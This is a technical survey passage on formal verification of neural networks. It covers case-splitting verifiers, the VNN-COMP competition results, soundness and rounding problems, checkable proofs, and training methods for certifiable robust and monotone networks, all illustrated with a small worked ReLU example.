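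The main experiments therefore relied on a search for counterexamples and on the second method, which cuts the input box into pieces and uses intervals to bound the slope on each piece. Like the Airbus analysis, this method reports how much of the space is proved monotone and how much is proved to violate the rule. For example, if the small network's second weight changes from −1.5 to −2.5, the slope is −0.5 for x above 0.5. The bounds on the full interval are [−2.5, 2], which prove neither monotonicity nor a violation. A cut at 0 proves the left half monotone, with slope 0, and gives bounds of [−0.5, 2] on the right half. A second cut at 0.5 divides the right half into pieces with slopes of exactly 2 and −0.5, so 75 percent of the full interval is proved monotone and 25 percent is proved to violate the rule.

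*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) instead leaves the large deep network out of the solver's problem. This network computes intermediate numbers z from the input, and a linear layer turns them into the output. Two small auxiliary networks compute lower and upper limits for each number in z from the same input, and the program clips z to those limits. The solver lets z take any value within the limits, so a proof holds whatever the deep network computes, and the solving time does not depend on that network's size. As in COMET, training alternates with a search for counterexamples. If the search ends with none left, the property is proved. If it runs out of time, the solver still provides an upper bound on the largest violation.

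Francobaldi and colleagues obtained a proof on all nine of their monotonicity tasks, in which the network had to approximate functions of the form x + α·sin(ωx). But for monotonicity, their formulation leaves the deep network no influence on the output. The solver compares inputs x′ ≤ x″, including x′ = x″, and chooses z separately for each. If the limits at some x allow the output to vary at all, the solver can take the highest output for x′ and the lowest for x″ and count the difference as a violation. Excluding identical inputs would not help, because the limits change continuously with x. The proof can therefore succeed only if the limits fix the output completely, apart from the solver's tolerance, and it then certifies the small auxiliary networks. Robustness avoids this problem because it allows the output to change by up to a chosen ε, so the deep network can still influence it.

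## 2021 to 2026: case splitting, competitions and trust in the verifiers

A bound that is too loose for a whole region is often good enough for parts of it. Branch and bound therefore starts by bounding the output over the whole region and, if the result is inconclusive, divides the region into cases. It bounds each case and keeps dividing the inconclusive ones until it has proved every case or found an input that breaks the property. MILP solvers have always worked this way, solving a linear program for each case. Since about 2021 the leading verifiers have instead used linear bound propagation, which a graphics processor can run on many cases at once. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes splitting either by cutting the input box into smaller boxes or by fixing the state of an unstable unit.

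For the small network f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 1.5·ReLU(x − 0.5), with x from −1 to 1, the best linear bounds put the output between −0.375 and 1.5. Now cut the interval at x = 0. On the left both units are off and the output is exactly 0. On the right the first unit is on, and the input of the second ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so its output lies between the lines x − 0.5 and 0.5x. This gives

1.25x ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.75.

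For x from 0 to 1, the output therefore lies between 0 and 1.25, and combining the two halves gives the true range, [0, 1.25]. The same split already proved monotonicity by limiting the slope to 0 on the left half and to [0.5, 2] on the right.

Intervals gain less from the split. On the right half they still give [−0.75, 2], so proving with intervals that the output stays above −0.1 requires another split at 0.5.

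### Carrying a split into the bounds

Fixing the state of a unit constrains both its output and the network's input. If the second unit is off, its output y₂ is 0 and x is at most 0.5. Plain bound propagation uses only the constraint on the output. It replaces y₂ with 0 and then computes the bound from the worst x in the whole box, including values at which the unit would be on.

The result can be worse than no split. Without a split, the upper bound on the output was 1.5. With the second unit off, the bound is x + 1, which reaches 2 at x = 1. With the unit on, it is 1.75 − 0.5x, which reaches 2.25 at x = −1.

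β-CROWN, a method from 2021, repairs this with Lagrange multipliers. Suppose a case requires z ≥ 0 for the input z of some unit. For any number β ≥ 0, the term βz is never negative in that case, so the maximum of f + βz over the *whole* box is a valid upper bound on f within the case. If the case requires z ≤ 0, the program subtracts βz instead, and for lower bounds the signs are reversed. (This β has nothing to do with the slope that had the same letter earlier.) As Akinwande and colleagues explain, the verifier optimises the multipliers together with the slopes α of the lower lines.

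With the second unit on, β = 0.5 turns the upper bound into

1.75 − 0.5x + 0.5(x − 0.5) = 1.5,

and with the unit off, β = 1 also gives 1.5. These are the best values a linear program could find for the two cases with the original limits on each unit. They are no better than the bound without a split, because the first unit's triangle still covers all inputs from −1 to 1.

A newer technique called Clip-and-Verify shrinks that triangle. The team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN added it in 2025, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It uses the conditions of a case to cut away parts of the input region and tighten the limits on the units inside the network. In the small network, "second unit off" clips the box to x ≤ 0.5. The first unit's upper line then changes from (x + 1)/2 to (x + 1)/3,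 and the upper bound on the output drops to 1. The table compares the upper bounds.

| Case | Condition ignored | With multipliers | With the box clipped | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second unit off | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Second unit on | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The team reported that clipping more than halved both the size of the problem and the running time when they verified neural Lyapunov functions, which prove that a controlled machine settles into a stable state.

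Multipliers can also show that a case is empty. Without them, splitting units could not prove the small network monotone, because the impossible case with the first unit off and the second on remained. That case requires x ≤ 0 and x − 0.5 ≥ 0. Giving both conditions the same multiplier β changes the lower bound on the slope to

−1.5 + βx − β(x − 0.5) = −1.5 + 0.5β.

The bound is 0 at β = 3 and grows without limit as β increases further, which is possible only if the case contains no inputs. The other three combinations have slopes of 0, 2 and 0.5, so splitting on units also proves monotonicity when multipliers are used.

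### Cutting planes

Once the search has ruled out a combination of states, it can record that fact for all other cases. A *cutting plane* is a linear inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation do not. In the small network the second unit is never on while the first is off, so their states satisfy

s₂ ≤ s₁.

This one inequality makes the slope 2s₁ − 1.5s₂ at least 0.5s₁, which is never negative, so the network is monotone and no further split is necessary. It does not improve the output bound of −0.375. Improving that bound requires the multi-neuron inequality y₂ ≤ 0.5y₁.

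α,β-CROWN has two components for this. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes to bound propagation, and BICCOS derives new ones from cases that branch and bound has already dealt with.

### Choosing where to split

Cutting the small network's interval anywhere between 0 and 0.5 works as well as cutting it at 0. A cut at −0.5 is nearly useless because the right-hand piece still contains both kinks. The lower bound on that piece's slope is still −1.5, and the bound on its output improves only from −0.375 to −0.25. In a large network, a poor choice early in the search doubles the work that follows, because the program must solve nearly the same problem twice.

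Most verifiers choose splits quickly, using scores based on the current bounds. Filtered Smart Branching, the usual rule in α,β-CROWN, uses such scores to make a shortlist, then computes the bounds that each split on it would produce. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, looked one level further ahead. For each candidate, their program simulates the split and then a second split inside each of the two cases before choosing. Because this is slow, they do it only near the top of the search tree, where a choice affects the most cases, and use a faster rule below.

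In Marabou, a solver descended from Reluplex, they scored a split by the number of other units it fixes. If it fixes a units in one case and b in the other, the score is

a·b/(a + b + 1).

Fixing nine units in one case and one in the other scores 0.8, while fixing five in each scores 2.3. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because an easy case saves little time if the other is as hard as the original problem.

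If the simulations show that a unit's input is positive in both cases of a trial split, it is positive everywhere, and the solver can treat the unit as on whichever split it finally picks. Davis and colleagues could do this in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where tighter limits on a unit can make later bounds looser. For example, under CROWN's area rule, a unit with limits −1 and 0.9 gets a lower line with slope 0, which stays at 0. If the lower limit rises to −0.8, the rule switches to slope 1, and the line falls as low as −0.8.

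Lookahead sped up both verifiers and let them solve up to 57 percent more problems.

Besides inputs and units, a program can split the sets of pixels that an attacker might change. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) certifies images against an attacker who may change any five pixels by any amount. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about 2.4 trillion sets of five, far too many to check one by one. The program starts with large groups of pixels and a minimum number of changes that must fall inside each group. Where linear bounds fail, it divides the group into smaller overlapping ones or fixes the position of one more changed pixel. Once all five positions are fixed, it uses a MILP solver. On fully connected networks, this verified 87.2 percent of the candidate images, compared with 42.5 percent for the strongest earlier method, and took 75 seconds on average.

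Akinwande and colleagues apply case splitting to networks that control a machine. Their program splits both the network's units and the range of the machine's state in a single search.

### More features, many more pieces

Input cuts work well when there are few inputs, but they can fail badly over a whole domain with many features, as the small network shows. If x is replaced with the average of d features, each between −1 and 1, the function is still monotone in every feature. But a program that bounds the two units separately can prove this on a piece of the box only if the average is at least 0 throughout the piece or at most 0.5 throughout it. On any other piece, its bounds allow the first unit to be off while the second is on.

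The full box has 2ᵈ corners, and the pieces have to cover all of them. A piece where the average never exceeds 0.5 contains at most 2^(3d/4) corners, because at most three quarters of the features can reach 1. A piece where the average never drops below 0 contains at most 2^(d/2), because at most half of the features can reach −1. The program therefore needs at least 2^(d/4) pieces, no matter where it cuts. The network needed two pieces with one feature, but it needs more than 1,000 with 40 features and more than a million with 80.

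Splitting units avoids this explosion, since the network still has two units and four combinations, whatever d is. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, accordingly splits the inputs of small problems and the units of large ReLU networks. Proving monotonicity over a whole domain is difficult with either strategy, because the large box must be cut into many more pieces and leaves few units stable, which greatly increases the number of combinations.

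### The yearly competition

The VNN-COMP competition is the main source of figures for comparing verifiers. A problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related problems form a benchmark, whose time limits should add up to no more than six hours. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal price. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion. Nobody knows the right answer to most problems in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample.

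Eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew. There were 16 regular benchmarks, which are those that at least half of the participants vote for, and 9 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 of 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. It solved 2,575 problems from the regular benchmarks, 1,493 by proving the property and 1,082 by finding a counterexample.

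The organisers presented the next results on July 24, 2026. There were 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table shows selected results from the report by Ladner and colleagues. The last column also counts reported violations for which the tool gave no valid counterexample.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
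| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

The newcomer in second place, Vibecheck, is largely the work of an AI model. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines most of the techniques described so far, including zonotopes (the kind of set DeepZ uses), optimised slopes, MILP solving and a branch-and-bound search on the graphics processor.

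SuperSimple is a baseline written by Konstantin Kaulen that runs an attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and never splits. On the collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu, it proved 54 of the 139 true properties. The three best tools, all of which split, proved all 139 and refuted the 47 false properties, within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Reluplex had taken hours on some of these problems. In 2026 PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds, not counting start-up, on each of the first 45.

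Other problems remain hard. α,β-CROWN solved 80 percent of the problems on networks that sort photographs into 100 classes. It solved 63 percent of a new set of 60 problems, in which Kaulen had deliberately included cases where the same verifier had run for up to 1,000 seconds or timed out.

Several benchmarks include monotonicity properties. One covers networks used inside computer systems, such as those that estimate how many entries a database query will return, and combines monotonicity requirements with limits on prediction error. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in this benchmark. Another, new in 2026, tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotone. All 50 of its properties are false, so it tests how well a tool finds violations but not how well it proves monotonicity. Four tools found all 50 counterexamples.

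### Remaining useful life

The Collins Aerospace benchmark is the clearest case of robustness and monotonicity side by side. Its three convolutional networks estimate how long an aircraft component will last. It includes robustness and monotonicity properties around single readings, and "if-then" properties, which require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever certain inputs lie in given ranges.

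In 2026 the benchmark had 62 problems, with an average time limit of just under six minutes. Seven tools solved all of them, proving 45 properties and refuting 17. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, proved the same 45 but found none of the counterexamples. The scores combine the three kinds of property, but since seven tools solved every problem, those tools could handle both local robustness and local monotonicity on these networks under the same time limits.

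The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace examined the same model in a joint report of April 2023, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*. They checked the model for monotonicity and for stability, which means that small changes in the readings cause only small changes in the estimate.

Monotonicity there concerns sensor readings over time. The network's input is a window of 400 to 800 readings, one per sensor per time step. Raising only one reading would represent a momentary spike, but a component that is wearing out produces a series of higher readings, and the estimate of its remaining life should fall in response.

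This makes the requirement different from monotonicity in each input. Suppose an estimate should fall when readings rise, and it depends on an earlier reading r₁ and a later reading r₂ as 100 + r₁ − 2r₂. Raising r₁ alone increases the estimate, so checking each input separately would report a violation. But if both readings rise by 1, the estimate falls by 1, as required. For shifts that affect all time steps equally, the *sum* of the derivatives over the window must have the right sign, even if some individual derivatives don't. A verifier has to bound that sum directly, because adding separate worst cases for each time step would again ignore that they depend on the same input.

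### Wrong answers

A certificate is reliable only if the program that issues it is, and wrong verdicts appear in the competitions every year. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty. Agate, an early prototype, received the most, 955. Its developer partly blamed its poor results on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Users can catch that kind of mistake by rerunning the counterexample, but a false proof is more dangerous because it gives them nothing to rerun.

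Two benchmarks exist mainly to catch false proofs. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers, half of them solvable, into networks. SuperSimple got 14 of them wrong and CORA got one wrong. The other benchmark, SoundnessBench, uses planted counterexamples. In 2025 every problem had one, so any proof pointed to a bug. The 2026 edition was less predictable, and five tools each proved 14 of its 60 properties. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty of the regular track there.

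On the other benchmarks, a false proof goes unnoticed unless some tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN managed 123 and Vibecheck 111. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks, and α,β-CROWN lost 38.5 points as a result, out of the 56 it lost overall. The score cannot show whether ACT was better than the other tools on these networks or faulty. ACT received ten penalties elsewhere, and the transformer benchmark's designers, who had removed nearly all images for which an attack succeeds, warned that the remaining problems might not expose unsound verifiers.

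The rules also give full credit to answers that are not certificates. SobolBox, which only samples and optimises, matched the best tools on a benchmark of 60 problems about an aircraft taxiing system. NNV and its successor n2v can fall back on a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Some developers now build soundness tests into their verifiers. ACT runs sample inputs through the real network and checks that every unit's value lies within the bounds it computed. A value outside these bounds proves that the verifier has a bug, but passing the test does not prove that the verifier is free of bugs.

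### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Because computers round numbers, a verdict can also depend on the machine. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they published two sets of results, one that accepted only strict violations and one that allowed a tolerance of one millionth. Kaulen and colleagues report that allowing the tolerance raised the number of incorrect results from 62 to 495. SobolBox accounted for 437 of the 495, but the counts also rose for NNV (from 0 to 19), CORA (from 2 to 20) and PyRAT (from 0 to 2).

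A tolerance creates a new problem because it changes the claim being checked. For example, the small network's lowest output is 0, so its output is always greater than −0.00005. But an output of 0 violates that claim "up to a tolerance of 0.0001", so a tool that returned x = −1 as a counterexample and a tool that proved the claim could both be right.

Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 compromise on judging counterexamples. A counterexample's input must satisfy the property's input conditions exactly. The organisers then run it through one fixed version of a standard program. If the output clearly violates the property, the counterexample counts in full and overrules any proof. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that proved the property. The standard program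 also rounds, so the outcome in cases very close to the limit depends on its version and on the processor.

Rounding threatens the two properties of this report unequally. Robustness usually has some slack. If the right label leads by 0.08, an error of a millionth changes nothing. Monotonicity has none, because two inputs can be so close together that the true difference between their outputs is smaller than the rounding error. Evaluate the small network in arithmetic with three significant digits, where it computes 2x − 1.5(x − 0.5) for x above 0.5:

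| x | 2x | 1.5(x − 0.5) | Rounded output | Exact output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.669 | 1.34 | 0.254 | 1.09 | 1.0845 |
| 0.671 | 1.34 | 0.257 | 1.08 | 1.0855 |

The exact output rises, but the rounded output falls. In 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, such drops are far smaller but still possible. A network certified as monotonic in exact arithmetic can therefore still show small drops when deployed. For a loan score, a drop in the seventh digit matters only if it moves an applicant across the threshold.

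One remedy is safe rounding, in which the verifier rounds every intermediate result down when computing a lower bound and up when computing an upper bound. In the example, at x = 0.669, the product 1.5·0.169 = 0.2535 becomes the interval [0.253, 0.254], and the output becomes [1.07, 1.09], which contains both the exact value and the rounded one. PyRAT's developers say it works this way on an ordinary processor, but they do not promise the same for graphics processors. Safe rounding protects the proof from the verifier's own rounding errors, but it cannot make the rounded network monotone.

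A more direct approach is to verify the program that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* introduces NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C files ranging from single activation functions to complete networks. Each file includes the libraries it needs and a safety property already known to hold or fail. General software verifiers can read these files and treat a network like any other code, including every rounding step.

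### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. A verdict of "proved" normally comes without evidence, so the user has to trust many thousands of lines of code. An AI model wrote most of Vibecheck's code, and the verifier's clean record in 2026 is strong test evidence but doesn't prove that the code is correct. A *proof-producing* verifier removes the need for this trust by recording its reasoning in a form that a much simpler program can check.

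For ReLU networks, the proof is a tree of splits with a few numbers at the end of each branch. The numbers come from Farkas' lemma. If a system of linear inequalities has no solution, then multiplying each inequality by a suitable non-negative number and adding the results gives an obvious contradiction, such as 1 ≤ 0. Checking these multipliers takes only multiplication and addition, even though finding them may take a long search.

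A very short proof of this kind shows that the small network's output stays above −0.1. It starts by assuming the opposite, 2y₁ − 1.5y₂ ≤ −0.1, and then splits on the second unit.

1. If the unit is off, y₂ is 0 and the assumption becomes 2y₁ ≤ −0.1. Twice the inequality y₁ ≥ 0 contradicts it.
2. If the unit is on, y₂ is x − 0.5. Twice the inequality y₁ ≥ x turns the assumption into 0.5x + 0.75 ≤ −0.1. Adding half of x ≥ 0.5 gives 1 ≤ −0.1.

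The certificate consists of one split and the numbers 2, 2 and 0.5. The 0.5 is the multiplier that β-CROWN would use for the lower bound in the same case, so a verifier that uses such multipliers has already computed much of what a proof needs. A checker can do the sums in exact fractions, which removes any rounding error from the verifier's search.

The proof checker must also be trusted. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote one in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and used the prover to show that the checker is sound. A bug in the verifier then cannot lead to a false certificate, though it can waste time or produce a proof that the checker rejects.

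Such proofs do not account for rounding in the deployed network, because the inequalities they combine describe exact arithmetic. They can also become very long, since a search with a million cases produces a proof with a million branches. VNN-COMP does not yet require them, but its 2025 and 2026 reports both list a longer-term goal of requiring a checkable proof for every property a tool declares proved.

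## Networks designed or trained to be easy to certify, up to 2026

Two networks of the same size can resist attacks about equally well but differ greatly in how often a verifier can prove them robust. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compared such pairs on small colour photographs in ten classes, where each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. In one pair, the network trained on attacked images labelled 88.2 percent of the unaltered test photographs correctly and withstood a standard set of attacks on 73.3 percent. A branch-and-bound verifier, given up to ten minutes per image, proved robustness for 1.2 percent of the first 500. The network trained to be certifiable labelled 81.6 percent correctly and withstood the attacks on 70.7 percent, and the verifier proved robustness for 64.4 percent.

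### Interval bounds in the training loss

Training lowers a *loss*, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. With two labels, if the correct one leads by m, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is close to zero for a large lead and grows as the lead shrinks. To make a network robust, training should lower the loss at the worst input in the box around each example. Finding that input exactly is as hard as verification, so training programs approximate it. Training on attacked images can underestimate the worst-case loss, because the attack may miss the worst input. *Certified training* overestimates the loss by replacing m with a guaranteed lower bound on the lead. In 2018 Gowal and colleagues computed that bound with intervals.

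Suppose again that a lender approves scores above 1.02, so the lead is f(x) − 1.02. The lender uses the small network f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 1.5·ReLU(x − 0.5), where y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of the two units. An applicant at x = 0.7 may move by 0.1 in either direction. The lowest true score in this box is 1.05, at x = 0.6. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.75, because it combines the lowest y₁, at x = 0.6, with the highest y₂, at x = 0.8.

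| What the loss is based on | Lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's own input, 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.654 |
| The worst input, 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.678 |
| Intervals on a small box, 0.60 to 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.693 |
| Intervals on the whole box, 0.6 to 0.8 | −0.27 | 0.837 |

Training can reduce the last loss by raising the score or by rearranging the weights to make the interval bounds tighter. For example, the same function written as 0.5y₁ + 0.75 − 1.5·ReLU(0.5 − y₁), which has exact interval bounds, has a loss of only 0.678. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites evidence that interval training tightens a network's bounds in this way. But pushing too hard for tight bounds lowers ordinary accuracy.

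Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues reduced that pressure in 2023 with SABR, which runs an attack, places a much smaller box around the input the attack found, and computes intervals only for that box. The small box must lie inside the original one, so the box in the table starts at 0.60 instead of being centred there. The loss of 0.693 is much closer to the true worst case than 0.837. It is not guaranteed to cover the rest of the original box, but training doesn't need that guarantee because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

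Other methods mix the two kinds of loss directly, with a number α setting the interval bound's share, from 0 (attacks alone) to 1 (intervals alone). CC-IBP averages the leads, and MTL-IBP averages the losses. With α = 0.1, averaging the leads in the example gives 0.9·0.03 − 0.1·0.27 = 0, the same lead as the small box gives.

In practice the best share can be far smaller. On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, Melis and colleagues tried values of α from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Accuracy on unaltered and attacked images rose steadily as α decreased. Certified accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply once the interval term became too weak to keep the network verifiable.

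### Why looser bounds train better

Training with linear bounds generally gives worse results than training with intervals, even though linear bounds are usually tighter on a network that is already trained. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) explains this by two properties that matter besides tightness: whether the bound changes continuously as the weights change, and how sensitive it is to those changes.

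In the small network, CROWN's area rule makes the lower bound on the output discontinuous. On the interval from −1 to 1, the rule gives a bound of −2. If a training step reduces the upper limit on the first unit's input to just below 1, the rule switches that unit's lower line from slope 1 to slope 0, and the bound jumps to about −0.75. Training follows the gradient of the loss, which does not reflect the coming jump. The interval bound stays near −0.75 before and after the switch.

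The paper also reports attempts to repair existing relaxations, in which improving one property often made another worse. The problem may lie more in the optimisation than in the tighter bounds. De Palma cites recent work showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, and attempts to make such training easier.

### Certified accuracy and ordinary accuracy

The two newest methods in the next table add a teacher, a network with the same layout that has undergone attack training but about which verifiers can prove very little. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network's last hidden layer to produce outputs close to those of the teacher's. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the new network to give an attacked image the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered image. Both methods keep an interval term so that the new network can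 be verified.

The table comes from Melis and colleagues. The first number in each cell is ordinary accuracy, the percentage of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. The second is certified accuracy, the percentage for which a verifier also proved that no permitted change alters the label.

| Method | Ten classes, 2 steps | Ten classes, 8 steps | TinyImageNet, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
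| Intervals on the whole box | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| SortNet (no ReLUs) | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

Since the plain interval loss, certified accuracy has risen by nine points for changes of 2 steps, but the ReLU networks have gained only half a point for changes of 8 steps. The smaller gain may be due to chance, since De Palma trained CC-Dist six times in this setting and got a certified accuracy of 35.05 percent with a margin of error of 0.50. Ordinary accuracy has improved but is still far below the 73.6 percent that the teacher used for AD-CERT achieved on unaltered photographs.

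Certified accuracy on handwritten digits is close to the maximum, at 98.5 percent for pixel changes of up to 0.1 and 94.0 percent for up to 0.3. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, CC-Dist reached 28.6 percent ordinary accuracy and 14.1 percent certified accuracy, with pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and pixel changes of one step.

Rankings like this also depend on the settings each group chose. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) searched the settings of every method and kept each network that no other beat on both ordinary and certified accuracy. In one comparison, the plain interval loss was best for users who prioritized ordinary accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP were best for those who prioritized certified accuracy.

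### Networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant

SortNet holds the lead for changes of 8 steps because its design limits how fast the scores can change. The certificate then needs no verifier. Suppose a network has Lipschitz constant L for Euclidean distance, so that moving the input by a distance r moves the whole list of scores by at most L·r. The difference between two scores then changes by at most √2·L·r. If the right label leads by m, it therefore stays ahead within a distance of

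m/(√2·L).

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that this formula alone achieves little. Almost every feed-forward network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the quick way to estimate it, multiplying the layers' constants, usually gives a value that is far too large. A useful method has to produce networks whose Lipschitz constant is known and small compared with their leads.

One solution is to build every layer so that it cannot increase distances. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, together with shifts of the image and an activation based on the absolute value. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is then 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained such networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet. Certified accuracy for Euclidean changes of size 1 was up to 8 percent higher than for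 earlier Lipschitz networks. Certifying an input takes one run of the network and one division, so the method works on networks far too large for branch and bound.

### Monotone networks since 2023

Monotone designs have changed in a similar way. Non-negative weights guarantee monotonicity without a verifier, but with ReLU they allow only convex functions. In 2023 Davor Runje and Sharath Shankaranarayana kept the non-negative weights and divided the units of each layer among three activations. The first is ReLU, the second its mirror image −ReLU(−z), and the third a bounded S-shaped function. The mirror image equals min(z, 0), so it rises up to zero and then stays flat, which lets a curve level off. Write M(z) = min(z, 0). With y₁ = ReLU(x), and for x up to 1,

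f(x) = 1.25 + 0.5·M(y₁ − 1) + 1.5·M(y₁ − 0.5)

is the small network again, this time without a negative weight.

Runje and Shankaranarayana's proof that their design approximates every monotone function needed the bounded activation, and it needed more layers as the number of features grew. In practice, a few layers worked well. Sartor and colleagues explained why in 2025 by proving that four layers are enough for any number of features, without the bounded activation, if ReLU and its mirror image alternate.

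The proof builds a network that passes through any n data points whose values respect monotonicity. It sorts the points by value, assuming for simplicity that no two values are equal.

1. The first layer has one ReLU for each pair of points. The higher-valued point b must exceed the lower-valued point a in at least one feature, or monotonicity would forbid its higher value. A cut between them in that feature separates the two. The unit returns 0 on a's side of the cut and a positive number on b's side.
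2. The second layer has one mirrored unit for each point a. It adds up the units that compare a with higher-valued points, using very large weights. If all of them are 0, it returns a fixed negative number. If any is positive, it returns 0. The unit therefore marks a region that contains a and no higher-valued point.
3. The third layer has one ReLU for each point a, which adds up the marks of all lower-valued points. It returns a fixed positive number where there are none and 0 elsewhere. Among the data points, it is therefore positive exactly at a and at those with higher values.
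4. The output layer adds the increase in value from each point to the next. These increases are positive, so its weights are too.

The second layer needs an activation that levels off for large positive inputs, and the third needs one that levels off for large negative inputs. ReLU alone fails because it is flat only for negative inputs. For 1,000 points the first layer has 499,500 units, so the construction proves that such networks exist but is not a practical way to build them.

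A mirrored ReLU between two layers with non-negative weights is equivalent to an ordinary ReLU between two layers with non-positive weights. In the small network, 1.5·M(y₁ − 0.5) equals −1.5·ReLU(0.5 − y₁). An ordinary ReLU network with four layers and no *positive* weights can therefore approximate every monotone function, although one with no negative weights cannot.

For practical use Sartor and colleagues removed the sign constraint altogether. Their layer splits the weight matrix into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻ and computes

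W⁺·ReLU(h) + W⁻·ReLU(−h) + b.

When an entry of h rises, ReLU(h) rises or stays the same, and ReLU(−h) falls or stays the same. The weights on ReLU(−h) are negative or zero, so neither weighted term can fall. Each weight can take either sign during training, and its sign determines which activation it multiplies.

The next table is from their experiments. Accuracies are in percent. The errors are root-mean-square for blog comments and mean squared for fuel economy.

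| Method | COMPAS, accuracy | Loan defaults, accuracy | Blog comments, error | Fuel economy, error | Heart disease, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, with solver | 68.8 | 65.2 | 0.159 | not given | not given |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoids | 69.3 | 65.2 | 0.154 | 10.31 | 89 |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana | 69.2 | 65.3 | 0.154 | 8.37 | 89 |
| Nolte, Kitouni and Williams | 69.3 | 65.4 | 0.160 | 7.58 | 90 |
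| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5 | 65.4 | 0.149 | 7.34 | 94 |

Most of these differences are small. The second row is surprising because networks with non-negative weights do better than the solver-certified ones on COMPAS and blog comments, whereas they were clearly behind on both tasks in the 2020 comparison by Liu and colleagues. The solver-certified networks' earlier advantage may have come from the choice of activation or better training rather than the freedom to use negative weights.

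### Monotone and Lipschitz at once

Ouail Kitouni, Niklas Nolte and Mike Williams published a design in 2023 that gives both guarantees by construction. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, write it as

f(x) = λ·(x₁ + … + x_d) + h(x),

where h is a network whose output changes by at most λ times the total change in the features. Every derivative of h therefore lies between −λ and λ, and every derivative of f lies between 0 and 2λ. The lower limit proves monotonicity and the upper one gives a robustness radius. For partial monotonicity, the sum contains only the chosen features.

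The small network fits this form with λ = 1. Subtracting x from f leaves a function with slopes of −1, 1 and −0.5, all within the limits. For the applicant at x = 0.7, the upper limit of 2 on the slope of f certifies a radius of 0.04 without any calculation over a box.

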